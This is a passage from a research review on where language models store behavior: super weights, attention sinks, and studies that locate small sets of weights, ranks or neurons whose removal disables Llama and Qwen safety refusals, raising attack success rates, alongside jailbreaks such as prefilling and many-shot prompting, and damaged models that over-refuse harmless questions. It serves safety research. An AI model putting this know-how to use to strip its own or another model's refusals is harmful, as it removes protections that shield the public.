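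The damaged model's predictions also suggest a general failure rather than missing facts. Yu and colleagues averaged Llama-7B's predictions over 500 LAMBADA prompts and found that removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the", while that of a period rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice is "the", at 9.0%. Such a low top probability means that the damaged model is uncertain rather than confidently wrong, and it favors words that are common in any text.

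### Can a model do without massive activations?

Models that have learned to rely on sinks perform worse without them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that removing the special token at the start of the text can badly damage a model trained with it. Shi and colleagues found that weakening a trained model's sinks slightly improved its scores, but they advise against eliminating them. These findings don't apply to models built without sinks from the start.

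The gate that Alibaba's Qwen team added to each attention head is the best-tested way to do this. Qiu and colleagues multiply a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current position:

gated output = output × sigmoid(x × W)

A gate value close to zero now switches a head off, so the head no longer needs a sink. Qiu and colleagues compared gates in several places by training versions of a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 400 billion tokens each. Sun and colleagues retrained a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

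| Model | Change | Largest activation | Sink measure | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, 15B | None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| | Gate on head outputs | 94 | 4.8% | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| | Gate on value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.82 | 59.2 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7B | None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 | – |
| | Gate on head outputs | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 | – |
| | Extra rescaling after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 | – |
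| | Rescaling replaced by a bounded function | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 | – |
| | No training on the first 1,024 positions | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 | – |

The two groups' figures aren't directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues average the largest activation over layers and report the share of attention on the first token, while Sun and colleagues report the single largest activation and the share of heads that act as sinks.

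In both studies, gating head outputs shrank the massive activations by more than 90% and removed nearly all of the sinks, and the gated models performed as well as ungated ones or slightly better. Extra weights don't explain the improvement. Qiu and colleagues' version with one gate value per head added only 1.6 million weights and raised MMLU to 60.05, while adding 201 million weights as extra heads instead left it at 58.45.

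The other results in the table show that massive activations and sinks can occur separately. Adding a rescaling step shrank the largest activation by 86%, but the sinks stayed. When Sun and colleagues trained the model only on predictions that had at least 1,024 tokens of earlier text, the largest activation grew tenfold and most of the sinks disappeared. They conclude that massive activations are one way sinks can form, that standard designs happen to favor it, and that sinks can also form in other ways. None of these changes made perplexity worse.

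Developers already use such designs. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, note that Alibaba uses the gate in Qwen3-Next. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes a different approach in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, where each head has a learned number that absorbs unused attention without belonging to any token. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, did not reproduce the gate's published benefit in models of about a million parameters. Those models are thousands of times smaller than the ones in the table, so this is weak evidence about large models.

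If super weights matter because they create massive activations, gated models shouldn't have any super weights. Nobody seems to have published a test that deletes single weights from a gated model to see whether it breaks. Smaller activations make it less likely that deleting one weight would break the model, but they don't rule it out. The restoration test shows that deleting a super weight also does damage in other ways, and a gated model could have weak points of its own.

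### Training only the super weights

Subramanian and colleagues asked whether training super weights is also a good way to teach a model something new. They trained OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 2,251 four-option science questions from ARC-Easy. In most runs, they trained only selected entries in the weight matrices. For comparison, they used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a matrix and trains a small correction that spreads over all of its entries.

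| What they trained in OLMo-1B | Weights trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| "Super weight" positions | 100 | 25.30% |
| "Super weight" positions | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbors | 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |
| LoRA on attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88% |

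Training the chosen positions reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of random positions in the same kind of matrix improved it. OLMo-7B's score also fell, from 73.3% to about 26%. The model's error on the training questions went down while its perplexity on other text rose sharply. Subramanian and colleagues suggest this happens because an important weight multiplies a very large activation, so a modest change to the weight has a huge effect on the output. Training changed the chosen weights by 8% on average, and by up to 31%.

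However, most of the weights Subramanian and colleagues trained can't have been super weights, because Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B and the smallest set trained has 100. Subramanian and colleagues also describe their selection inconsistently, in one place as the largest weights in the model and in another as the positions that activation spikes reveal. The comparison with random positions comes from a single training run on the smaller model.

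The experiment also can't show where a model stores what it knows, because a weight could hold information and still be too sensitive to adjust on its own. The LoRA result is slightly more informative. Training only the attention matrices improves the model's score while leaving every super weight in the down-projections unchanged, so other weights can store new ability. This doesn't prove that they stored the old ability too. The restoration test is better evidence of where the old ability was stored.

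### What happens to refusals?

Because a chat model keeps its base model's super weights, deleting one should disable refusals along with everything else. No one seems to have published a test of this. Yu and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy but not refusals, though their list of models includes chat versions.

The usual way of scoring refusals would be misleading here, because a model that produces gibberish neither refuses a harmful request nor complies with it. A phrase matcher would find no refusals and report an attack success rate near 100%, while a judge looking for usable instructions would report one near zero. Neither result would show that the model had become more dangerous or safer.

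Comparing the phrase matcher's result with multiple-choice scores would also make safety look more fragile than capability, because a model has to write a coherent sentence to refuse but needs only a slight preference for the right option to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Refusals would drop to zero, while Llama-7B without its super weight keeps about 16% of its above-chance accuracy. LAMBADA is a closer match for refusal, and the damaged model loses almost all of its accuracy on that test.

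A fairer test would treat refusal as a multiple-choice question too, by checking whether the damaged model still gives a standard refusal a higher probability than the start of a compliant answer. The test would need to account for the damaged model giving common words a higher probability, since many refusals begin with "I". Another option is to shrink the super weight gradually instead of deleting it. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy while scaling the weight from zero to three times its original size. Measuring refusals over the same range would show whether, while the model can still write, they fail before, after or together with its skills.

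## How few weights do refusals depend on?

Deleting a super weight breaks a model's refusals along with everything else, so it can't show how many weights matter to refusals and to little else. Researchers have to search for those weights. Many such searches build on the one Wei and colleagues ran on the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They chose these models because Meta had released the weights and trained the models extensively for safety.

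A refusal also depends on ordinary abilities. To turn down a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to recognize that the request is for a list of steps and that fraud is illegal, and then write a suitable reply. So many of the weights behind a refusal are also used for other tasks. Wei and colleagues looked for the smallest set of weights that contributes only to safety.

### Subtracting one ranking from another

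Their main method uses the weight-times-gradient score mentioned earlier, which is called SNIP and comes from a 2019 technique for shrinking networks:

score of W_ij = average over examples of |W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij|

Here L is −log p(response | prompt), the model's error on a given response.

Wei and colleagues scored every weight twice, using 128 examples each time. The first set paired harmful requests with refusals that Llama-2 7B chat had written. The second contained ordinary instructions and answers, without anything related to safety. In each row of each matrix, they listed the top q% of weights for refusals and the top p% for ordinary instructions. They then deleted the weights that were on the refusal list but not on the ordinary one:

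safety-critical weights = (top q% for refusals) − (top p% for ordinary instructions)

An invented row of five weights shows how this works.

| Weight | Value | Gradient on refusals | Refusal score | Gradient on ordinary text | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
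| E | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

If each list holds two weights, the refusal list is A and B, and the ordinary list is A and D. Subtracting the ordinary list from the refusal list leaves only B. Without this step, the method would also delete A, which matters even more to ordinary text than to refusals.

A second method looks for directions in a weight matrix's outputs instead of single weights. Wei and colleagues recorded each matrix's outputs on refusals and found the directions in which they varied most, then did the same for ordinary text. They then removed the part of the main refusal directions perpendicular to the main ordinary ones. If ordinary outputs varied from west to east on a map and refusals from southwest to northeast, the method would remove only the northward part of the refusal direction. They call the part of a matrix that writes to one direction a "rank". Removing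 a single rank can slightly change every weight in the matrix, so a few ranks are not the same as a few weights.

### What removal did to Llama-2 chat

The table gives some of the results for the 7B model. The last column corrects accuracy for guessing, with chance at 0.375.

| What Wei and colleagues removed | Attack success, ordinary use | Attack success, optimized strings added | Accuracy | Above-chance retention |
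|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0.58 | 100% |
| 0.86% of weights, after subtraction | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 100% |
| 2.10% of weights, after subtraction | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 2.41% of weights, after subtraction | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 66% |
| 6 of 4,096 ranks, after subtraction | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 100% |
| Top-scoring weights, no subtraction | – | – | about 0.35 | none |
| Top-scoring rank, no subtraction | – | – | 0.38 | 2% |

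In the best-known result, Wei and colleagues deleted under 3% of the weights and raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. But a model with an accuracy of 0.5 has lost 39% of its above-chance accuracy, and the model with 2.41% of its weights deleted had lost about a third. That 2.41% is also about 156 million of the roughly 6.5 billion weights in the Llama-2 7B matrices they searched, whereas one weight is enough to wreck the whole model.

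Smaller deletions did less harm to both behaviors. After losing 0.86% of its weights, the model kept its full accuracy and still refused 94 of 100 harmful requests in ordinary use. It failed mainly under attack, and the optimized strings sometimes worked on the intact model too. Wei and colleagues list ten settings for the 7B model, and every setting that removes most ordinary refusals also lowers accuracy to 0.53 or less. These ten settings were the best from a wide search, so results on new requests might be a little weaker.

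Removing ranks separated safety behavior from capabilities more cleanly. With six ranks removed from each matrix, the 7B model answered 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use, and its accuracy didn't change. The 13B model was more resistant. In four of its five listed settings, accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.62 and attack success between 0.30 and 0.41. In the fifth, attack success reached 0.91, but accuracy was only 0.52.

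Without subtraction, Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, whatever else those weights did. The model lost its refusals, and its accuracy fell to about 0.35, slightly worse than guessing. Removing just the top rank for refusals lowered accuracy to 0.38, about as good as guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that such a model can no longer write grammatical text, and that this undermines its refusals. They give the share of weights deleted as the top 0.01%, but that is less than one weight in a row of 4,096, so they may mean 1%.

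The two lists overlap heavily, which explains the collapse. When each list held the top 1% of weights, subtracting the ordinary-text list from the refusal list left 0.63% of the model's weights, so 37% of the top refusal weights were also top weights for ordinary text. Two unrelated lists would share about 1% of their weights. When each list held the top 5%, about half were shared. The overlap was smaller in MLP blocks than in attention blocks.

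The super weight is probably one of the shared weights, because it is large and sits on a neuron with an enormous activation, so it should rank near the top of its row for any kind of text. If so, the subtraction leaves it in place, while deleting weights by refusal score alone would remove it. Wei and colleagues didn't test this, and no one had published the location of Llama-2's super weight when they did their work.

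The 3% figure therefore depends on how the search defines its target. The search counts weights that rank high for refusals and lower for ordinary text, so it leaves out the many weights that both need. Without those shared weights, the model could not refuse anything.

### Do different searches find the same weights?

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* ranks weights by a different score, |σ × ∂S/∂W|, and finds a strong effect from even fewer weights. S is the average probability that a separate judge model assigns to a response being safe, and σ is the standard deviation of the weights, an estimate of how far a weight is likely to move. The researchers added random noise to the top-ranked weights and had GPT-4o judge the model's responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

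| Model | Unchanged | Noise on top 0.1% | Noise on top 1% | Noise on random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 15.3 | 42.4 | 59.1 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3 70B, instruction-tuned | 16.2 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned | 3.2 | 17.6 | 24.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base model | 55.1 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 55.1 |

Noise on the top 1% of weights by SNIP score raised Llama-3 8B's attack success rate only to 37.6%, so the new score is better at finding weights that affect safety. But the new score doesn't exclude weights that also matter to other behaviors, and this comparison doesn't measure skills, so it can't show whether the noise affected safety alone. The noise may have affected other behaviors too, because the base model's attack success rate also rose, even though it had no dedicated refusal training to lose.

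In ordinary (dense) models, many of the weights ranked most critical to safety were in the middle layers, especially in the matrices that produce the attention heads' value vectors. In mixture-of-experts models, they were mostly in experts in the late layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts, whose loss ruins its writing, are in layers 1 to 3 of 48, so its most safety-critical weights seem to be far from them.

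Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether a search returns the same weights when the examples change. They ran several methods on ten sets of harmful requests, so each method produced ten lists of weights. They measured overlap as the number of weights on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one. With SNIP scores, the overlap was 0.28 to 0.46 in four models, and it fell to 0.15 to 0.26 after they removed the weights that matter for ordinary instructions. With Wanda, a score based on the size of a weight and of its inputs, the overlap was 0.55 to 0.72 and fell to 0.25 to 0.37 after the same step.

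When each set of requests covered a single topic, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking, the SNIP and Wanda lists overlapped more between topics that were closer in meaning. A search may therefore find weights for refusing a particular kind of request. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably.

Their evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. Ten unrelated lists of the top 5% of weights would have almost no weights in common, so an overlap of 0.2 is far above chance. We would also expect low overlap if deleting any one of several different sets of weights were enough to break refusals. In the ten-weight toy model, deleting any five of the seven weights that support only refusal breaks refusal, so two searches could correctly return different sets of five. Li, Su and colleagues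 compared the lists but did not test whether deleting only the shared weights would stop a model from refusing.

Some redundancy would also fit with Wei and colleagues' finding that freezing the top safety weights did little to protect refusals during fine-tuning.

The number of weights that refusals depend on also varies with training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the subtraction test on four models before and after extra training meant to make refusals harder to disable. When the researchers removed safety-critical units, the retrained models kept more of their refusals and lost more accuracy on harmless tasks than the originals did. Refusals were less separable from skills in the retrained models, so the clean separation in Llama-2 can vary with training.

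### Neurons and attention heads behind a refusal

Other researchers look for whole neurons or attention heads. *From Detection to Refusal* divides refusal into three parts. It identifies them by comparing prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to make a "bomb" and a "model". Detection heads are attention heads that attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. Refusal heads write to the residual stream in the direction that distinguishes refusals from helpful answers. Safety neurons, which are in MLP blocks, write in the same direction.

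In six models, zeroing the top detection heads sharply reduced the refusal heads' output, and zeroing the top safety neurons reduced it even more. Zeroing the same number of random heads or neurons had little effect. The largest tests zeroed 5% of the heads or 3% of the neurons, so these sets aren't especially small. The tests also measured an internal signal, and a weaker signal doesn't always mean that the model stops refusing.

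The researchers then swapped the detection heads' outputs between harmful and harmless prompts, leaving the rest of the computation unchanged. In five models, giving harmful prompts the outputs from harmless ones closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' signal, while the reverse swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%. This asymmetry would make sense if any of several signals can trigger a refusal, because supplying one is then easier than blocking them all. In Llama-3-8B, the effects were only 0.7% and 18.2%, so its refusals seem to depend much less on these heads.

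Information about harm is spread across many more parts of the model than a refusal depends on. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2 7B chat. About half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy, and even the worst reached 78%. But removing the heads whose classifiers were most accurate broke refusals less cleanly than the subtraction method did, so a head can carry information about harm that the model doesn't need in order to refuse.

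Searching for weights by the effect of removing them can find much smaller sets that refusals depend on. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which removing a single attention head from Llama-2 raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 0.04 to 0.64. The removal affected 0.006% of the model's weights.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful searches, on ten recent models that accept both text and images. They set a neuron's activation to its average on harmless requests rather than to zero, a gentler change that is less likely to cause unrelated damage. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron only if this lowered the probability of a refusal more than the same change to randomly chosen neurons did.

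They also repeated the search twice, each time after silencing the neurons they had already found. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set, and the later rounds found neurons that had served as backups. Qin and colleagues' critical units behave similarly, since their two small Llama models collapsed only when all four units were gone.

The final sets had between 48 and 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the model's neurons or less. Silencing them lowered refusals of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from 87 points in a model with 2 billion parameters to 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B, which still refused about 90% of requests after losing 100 neurons. Larger models didn't need larger sets. Silencing the neurons had little effect on skills. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested, and perplexity improved slightly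 in the model that lost the most refusals.

In these results, refusals are easier to separate from capabilities than in Wei and colleagues' deletions of single weights, at least for text requests. For harmful images paired with a neutral question, the same search found at most nine neurons per model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new images. Li, Zhang and colleagues think the signals behind these refusals are spread over many more directions in the residual stream.

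Restoring refusals may take more neurons than removing them, because removal only has to break one necessary step, while restoration has to supply everything that is missing. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that earlier researchers restored 90% of safety behavior by intervening on about 5% of neurons, which overlapped significantly with the neurons for helpfulness.

### Fewer refusals or more harmful answers?

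A model can stop using its stock refusal without giving any harmful help. Liu and colleagues found an example in Qwen3-4B. They compared each neuron's activation on a harmful request and on a slightly altered copy, then multiplied the difference by how strongly the neuron pushes the model toward the opening words of a refusal. They used these scores to pick 50 of the model's 350,208 neurons, all in the last fifth of the network. Removing them zeroes about 128,000 weights, or 0.003% of the model.

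Removing these 50 neurons reduced the model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. It also changed the form of about 80% of the model's responses to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. Of these responses, 296 changed from a stock refusal to a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, 96 became unclear, and only three complied, each with a disclaimer. The 50 neurons mostly control how the model phrases a refusal. The model still gave warnings even after 500 neurons were removed.

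Another table in the same paper seems to conflict with this. Liu and colleagues report that, on the small set of prompts they used to find the neurons, the model complied with 12 of the 14 requests it had originally refused. In that test, they generated only 60 tokens per response and may have counted any response that didn't open with a refusal as compliant. The result for 520 requests is more informative because the set is larger and warnings have a separate category.

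The method also works less well on other models. Removing the top 50 neurons reduced the preference for refusal words by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but didn't reduce it in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2's refusals may depend on parts of the network that this search doesn't cover.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found a similar difference between refusing less and helping more. Silencing 0.1% of MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models lowered their refusal rates by 32 to 85 percentage points without making their responses incoherent. But when another model graded the responses for harmful content, the scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for Qwen.

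Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference as the fall in refusals counted by a judge model divided by the fall counted by a phrase matcher. The ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across their ten models. A ratio of 0.09 means that when the number of responses with stock refusal phrases fell by 100, the number of refusals according to the judge fell by only about nine. In models with a ratio near or above 1, most responses that lost these phrases were no longer refusals.

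Wei and colleagues scored the Llama-2 responses with a phrase matcher, so their attack success rate of 0.92 could include some warnings whose wording the matcher doesn't recognize, as well as some incoherent text. Multiple-choice accuracy can't rule out either. Using a judge to grade responses from the same damaged models would show how much of the 0.92 is harmful help.

In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found that forcing one neuron to an abnormal value made seven models give coherent answers to most harmful requests, though the simplest version of the method lowered MMLU scores by 8.8 points on average. Deleting a neuron only removes what it adds to the residual stream, while forcing it to an abnormal value can add a large signal that works against refusal. Forcing a single neuron may therefore override refusals that would survive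 its deletion.

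## Can a particular skill be removed as cleanly as refusals?

Refusing harmful requests is one of a model's many behaviors, so removing it should be compared with removing one skill, such as arithmetic, rather than with deleting the super weight, which breaks everything the model does. If researchers can remove arithmetic as cleanly as refusals, then clean removal is possible in language models generally and is little evidence that safety behavior is especially easy to break.

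### Cutting out arithmetic

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, ran nearly the same search for mathematics that Wei and colleagues had run for refusals. They used the Wanda score, which needs no gradients:

score of W_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

‖X_j‖ is the overall size of the matrix's j-th input across the tokens of an example, so a weight scores highly if both it and its input are large. They added up each weight's scores over 500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and separately over 500 examples with little or no arithmetic, taken from either MMLU or RACE, a reading comprehension test. In each layer, they listed the top K% of weights for each kind of text and, like Wei and colleagues, kept only the weights on the arithmetic list that weren't on the other.

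The subtraction matters as much here as it does for refusals. Without it, the five models Christ and colleagues tested (one to eight billion weights) lost their other abilities along with their arithmetic. With it, the models still lost almost all of their accuracy on GSM8K, but their scores on RACE and MMLU fell only about as much as when the same number of weights was deleted at random. In Llama-3.2-1B, the deleted set was 1.51% of the model's weights with MMLU as the filter and 1.84% with RACE. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) puts that model's size at 1.24 billion weights, so these sets contain about 19 million and 23 million weights.

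*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on two of the same models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on Qwen3-4B, and published detailed scores. The table gives some of the results with RACE as the filter. The cutoff is the share of weights on each list, so the share deleted can't be larger than that. The last column corrects for guessing, since RACE has four options per question.

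| Model | Cutoff | GSM8K accuracy lost | Above-chance retention on RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.5% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 97% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 66% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 98% | 89% |

When Wei and colleagues deleted 2.41% of the weights in Llama-2 7B chat, the model answered 92% of harmful requests and kept 66% of its above-chance accuracy. By that standard, arithmetic can be removed more cleanly than refusals. But RACE is a weak test of collateral damage, because the intact Llama-3.2-1B gets only 38% of its questions right and so can't drop much before reaching chance. With MMLU as both filter and test, Llama-3.2-1B kept 85% of its above-chance accuracy after losing over 90% of its arithmetic, and Qwen3-4B kept about 90% of its above-chance accuracy.

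A more serious worry is that the deletions may simply have made the models bad at writing several sentences in a row. That would make accuracy collapse on GSM8K, which requires a long written answer, but barely change it on RACE and MMLU, which are multiple-choice. Christ and colleagues have some evidence against this. Accuracy also collapsed on MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematics, and perplexity on Wikipedia text mostly held steady. In one of their sample outputs, the damaged Llama-3.2-1B is asked how much more money a girl needs to buy a wallet, and it keeps repeating that her grandparents gave her $15. The same model can still pick an option and justify it in fluent prose when asked for a psychiatric diagnosis.

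GSM8K scores also depend on how a model formats its answers. When Shomali and colleagues deleted about 16,000 weights from Qwen3-4B, its score rose by 19%, mostly because it wrote shorter answers in the expected format. With a more lenient scoring rule, the gain was less than 5%.

The arithmetic weights have no single point of failure. When Shomali and colleagues deleted random portions of them, the damage grew roughly in proportion to the share deleted. Christ and colleagues found the weights spread fairly evenly over the model's layers. When they repeated the search with different examples, at least 100 each time, about 95% of the weights were the same. Li, Su and colleagues found much less agreement between searches for refusal weights, but they used a far stricter measure, counting only weights that appeared on all ten of their lists.

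None of these researchers checked whether a model that can no longer do arithmetic still refuses harmful requests. Their filters protected reading and general knowledge but not refusals, so the arithmetic set could include weights the model needs to refuse requests.

### Code, languages and translation

The evidence for other skills is patchier. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed whole neurons from four Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics or code. They ranked neurons by how much more active they were on the specialty than on reading questions and everyday dialogue. Removing the top 5% in each layer nearly destroyed the specialty, and removing the top 10% destroyed it, while the models' answers to the other two kinds of prompt stayed fairly close to the originals. Removing the bottom 10% instead lowered the larger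 mathematics model's score from 94.5% to 92.2%.

Ten percent of neurons is a lot compared with the roughly 0.01% that Li, Zhang and colleagues needed to reduce refusals, although they tested each neuron's effect instead of relying on its activity. Siam and colleagues chose not to filter out coding neurons when looking for mathematical ones, or the reverse, because earlier work suggests that the two skills share much of their structure. Their results therefore don't show that a model can lose one skill and keep the other.

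Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, report a cleaner separation. For most of the skills they tested, which included mathematics, Python and reading comprehension in seven languages, performance on the target skill fell by over 80% and on other skills by under 10%. But their best method does not change the weights. It detects from the model's internal state when a query calls for the unwanted skill and makes the model abstain. This shows that the model represents different kinds of query differently, but not that it handles them with different weights.

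A model's ability in one language can be partly separated from its ability in others. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), zeroing the weights that mattered to all three languages tested raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude, while zeroing those that mattered mainly to one language did more selective damage. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar result for activations. Suppressing two of the many features that make up a model's internal state, both associated with the same language, hurt its predictions in that language far more than in others.

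*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) provides a counterexample. It studies neurons that convert a model's internal state between a particular language and a representation shared by all languages. Switching off 1,000 of these neurons in Llama-3 8B often produced gibberish, but sometimes the model gave a sensible answer in the wrong language, so it could still work out an answer but not express it in the right language. Aya Expanse 8B stayed mostly coherent with 1,000 of its neurons switched off.

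How cleanly a skill can be removed seems to depend on how much other abilities rely on it. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes using low-rank changes, which alter a few directions in each weight matrix, to target 24 abilities in Llama-3.2-1B one at a time. Accuracy on translation fell from 82.5% to 57.5%, with no drop in overall capability or rise in perplexity. Accuracy on general language generation, which almost every task requires, fell by a similar amount, from 100% to 77.8%, but perplexity rose from 11 to 51 and the overall capability score dropped from 0.497 to 0.415.

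### Removing harmful answers instead of refusals

A model that can write a harmful answer normally refuses to, unless something bypasses the refusal. Wei and colleagues removed the refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) later removed the ability to write the answer. That ability is a capability, though it is connected with safety, and their method is similar enough to the earlier one that the two results can be compared directly.

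They start from the SNIP score but keep its sign:

score of W_ij = average over examples of W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij

L is the model's error on a harmful answer, and a weight's score is the weight times its gradient. Deleting a weight changes it by −W_ij, so L changes by roughly minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −1.6 has a score of −0.8. Deleting it raises L by about 0.8, which makes the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient were +1.6, the score would be +0.8, and deleting the weight would make the harmful answer more likely. The unsigned score is 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't show which effect the deletion would have.

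Orgad and colleagues first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. They scored every weight on these answers and on 412 ordinary instructions, which they call the preservation set. For the preservation set, they used absolute values to protect weights with a large effect in either direction. They then deleted the weights with the most negative scores on the harmful answers, except those that ranked near the top on the preservation set.

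The deleted sets contain only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights for Llama-3.1-8B. Before the subtraction, the cutoff for this model would have allowed about 320,000 deletions. By these figures, at least three-quarters of the weights that contribute most to harmful answers were also important for ordinary ones.

The table shows the results for two models. It includes a second experiment, in which Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most positive scores, at the opposite end of the ranking, which suppress harmful answers. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 and measures both whether the model complies and how specific and useful its answer is. The intact models and those without harmful-answer weights were tested with a jailbreak called prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and the model continues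 from there. The models without refusal weights needed no jailbreak. Accuracy is the average score on six multiple-choice tests. Guessing would average 0.375, as it would on the six tests Wei and colleagues used.

| Model and deletion | Harmfulness | Refusal rate | Trivia accuracy | Six-test accuracy | Above-chance retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 0.55 | 85% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 100% |
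| without harmful-answer weights | 0.04 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 80% |
| without refusal weights | 0.73 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, intact | 0.17 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.66 | 100% |
| without harmful-answer weights | 0.00 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 86% |
| without refusal weights | 0.78 | 4% | 0.69 | 0.67 | over 100% |

Deleting the harmful-answer weights nearly eliminated harmful answers under prefilling, but it also removed a fifth of Llama's above-chance accuracy and a seventh of Qwen's. Deleting refusal weights reduced accuracy less. By these figures, refusals can be removed more cleanly than the ability to give harmful answers.

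Orgad and colleagues found that refusals could be removed less cleanly when they tested closely related abilities. They asked the models to explain why a request was harmful, and another model graded the explanations out of 5. Removing Llama's refusal weights lowered its average score from 4.6 to 3.0, while removing its harmful-answer weights instead lowered it to 4.2.

### Is the ability really gone?

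A model that gives fewer harmful answers might just be refusing more, and the refusal rates in the table rose or stayed at 100%. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in the damaged models and also applied prefilling. The models then often produced broken text, such as one letter repeated, where an intact model would have written instructions. Deleting random weights of the same sizes from the same matrices had almost no effect.

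Under this combined attack, the reduction was smaller. On requests not used in the search, Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness fell from 0.67 to 0.35. After the same treatment, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. The reduction also varied across other jailbreaks. With requests translated into other languages and a role-playing instruction added, the intact Llama scored 0.24 and the damaged one 0.001. With the prompt filled with 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, the intact model scored 0.43 and the damaged one 0.24. With 16 such exchanges, the damaged model scored slightly higher than the intact one.

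Deleting the weights found for one category of harmful request substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. Orgad and colleagues repeated the search using requests from a single category, such as malware, and tested the damaged model on another, such as hate speech. They removed any request that belonged to both categories, so a request for malware that steals personal data couldn't count toward both malware and privacy. The sets of weights for different categories overlapped a good deal, and they had almost nothing in common with the weights for answering trivia questions.

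Among ordinary abilities, following instructions declined the most, partly because the damaged models refused too often. Orgad and colleagues tested this with harmless questions about personal finance, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 2% to 70%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered nearly all of them but apologized first 73% of the time.

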